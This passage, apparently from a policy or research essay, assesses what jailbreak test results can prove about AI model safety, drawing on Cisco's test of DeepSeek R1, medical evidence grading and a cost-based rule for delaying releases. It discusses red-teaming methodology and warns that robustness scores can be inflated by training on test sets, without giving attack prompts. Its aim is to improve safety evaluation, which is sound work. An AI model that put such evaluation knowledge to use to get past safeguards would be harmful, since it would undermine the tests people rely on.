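An experiment can provide strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. Cisco's 50-request test proved that R1 had a serious weakness, but it couldn't show whether R1 was less safe than Llama. The thresholds in the next table are rules of thumb.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Usual discount | What would raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
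| A weakness exists | One complete harmful response that a competent person has read, from a model that refuses the plain request | None for a small sample; a large one if only an automated judge read the response | An outside team repeats it, and an expert confirms that the content is correct |
| A model or defence is robust | Failed attacks by people who adapted to the defence, using methods that work on a breakable model | Treat success against a fixed list of prompts as evidence about that list only | Several independent campaigns and requests the developer has never seen |
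| One attack or model beats another | The same requests, judge and number of tries, with results for each request | Without paired results, ignore gaps below about 20 points on 50 requests or 10 points on 200 | The order stays the same with a second judge and a second test set |
| Real-world harm is likely | Evidence that the answers are correct and give people abilities they would otherwise lack | Give the success rate alone very little weight | Experiments on what people can do with the model, and records of actual misuse |

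Claims of robustness need the most suspicion, because developers can train their models on the test. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained to resist attacks on a particular set of requests looks more robust on that set and on similar ones. They suggest that test developers release previously withheld requests regularly, perhaps every three months. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some test sets under controlled access. NIST is launching a programme to give researchers a sequestered testbed, which could serve a similar purpose if developers can't see its contents in advance.

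Laboratories and governments should give a comparison more weight the further the difference exceeds the error from known sources. Beyer and colleagues saw one attack's success rate vary by 14 points between reasonable setups, so two teams' results should differ by well over 14 points before anyone attributes the difference to the models. The 86-point gap in the DeepSeek evaluation far exceeds that, but most gaps between neighbouring attacks in published tables are too small.

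Claims about real-world harm need the most evidence beyond a success rate. For someone to cause harm with a jailbreak, they must want to, the jailbreak must work, the answer must be correct and contain information they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and they must manage to act on it. The success rate measures only how often the jailbreak works, and even a large reduction in it may not help much. If a defence halves the rate from 94% to 47% per try, someone who can make five independent tries will still succeed about 96% of the time.

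Researchers can measure how much a model's answers help people through uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. NIST has published draft practices for evaluating uplift and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. These studies take far longer than a jailbreak test because they need human participants. They are also hard to run safely on the most dangerous subjects, so researchers often have to use harmless substitute tasks.

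### What medicine does differently

Many medical guideline groups use a system called GRADE, which rates confidence in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were biased, the estimates were imprecise, the results were inconsistent, the evidence was indirect, or unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise a low rating when an effect is very large.

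All five reasons for lowering a rating apply to jailbreak research. A lenient judge biases the results, a set of 50 requests gives an imprecise estimate, and success rates vary between runs and models. Test requests are also only indirect evidence about real attacks, and researchers may not publish their failures. The allowance for large effects applies too, so Cisco's small test could still establish that R1 was far more vulnerable than o1.

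A repeatable jailbreak is good evidence that a model's safeguards can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they do. Doctors treat a single well-documented case the same way. If a patient gets a rash every time they take a drug and recovers each time they stop, doctors have good evidence that the drug can cause a rash, but they still don't know how often it does.

Kaur draws two other lessons from drug regulation. Early regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and after disasters such as thalidomide they began to require larger trials with designs registered in advance. Medical researchers learned to distrust surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In the late 1980s, for example, a large trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. An attack success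 rate is a surrogate for harm, and no one has shown how well it predicts harm.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Jailbreak researchers can send the same request with and without the attack, so they can show what caused a response much more easily than doctors can. But their evidence goes out of date sooner, because developers update models and attackers adapt to defences. Jailbreak tests also take hours where drug trials take years, so researchers have less excuse for relying on a single test.

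### Acting on weak evidence

Sometimes a decision can't wait for good evidence. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from the cost of mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release is the better choice only if a clean test shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least

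L × O

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds are even, the required factor is 100. Reaching that factor takes 915 requests if the feared harm rate is 1%, and about 100 times as many if it is 0.01%.

By the same reasoning, a weak study can justify a delay. With L at 100, delay is better whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds about 1%. Suppose a laboratory puts that chance at 0.5%, and then a small study produces a result three times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. The chance rises to about 1.5%, so the laboratory should delay even though the model is still very probably safe. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, L could be far higher than 100.

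One objection is that nobody knows L. If the laboratory had set it at 200 instead of 100, delay would have been justified even without the study, so the evidence would have made no difference. People who already favour a restriction can choose a value that justifies it, then cite whichever study is available.

False alarms also do harm that is easy to overlook. When the US government acted on a disputed jailbreak in June 2026, customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, including those who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Officials who respond to every alarming percentage give researchers and security companies a reason to produce more of them. Governments may be more willing to believe a weak result about a foreign competitor than about a domestic company.

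Acting early is easiest to justify when the action takes little effort and is easy to reverse. A developer that receives a working jailbreak can confirm it the same day, block it and watch for similar attempts, without knowing whether its success rate is 30% or 90%. Banning a model or excluding it from government contracts is harder to undo, and officials can usually have a second team repeat the test first, with new requests and a different judge. Cisco's original test cost less than $50. If criminals are already using the weakness, waiting even a few days is harder to justify, and one confirmed success is enough reason to restrict access while testing continues.
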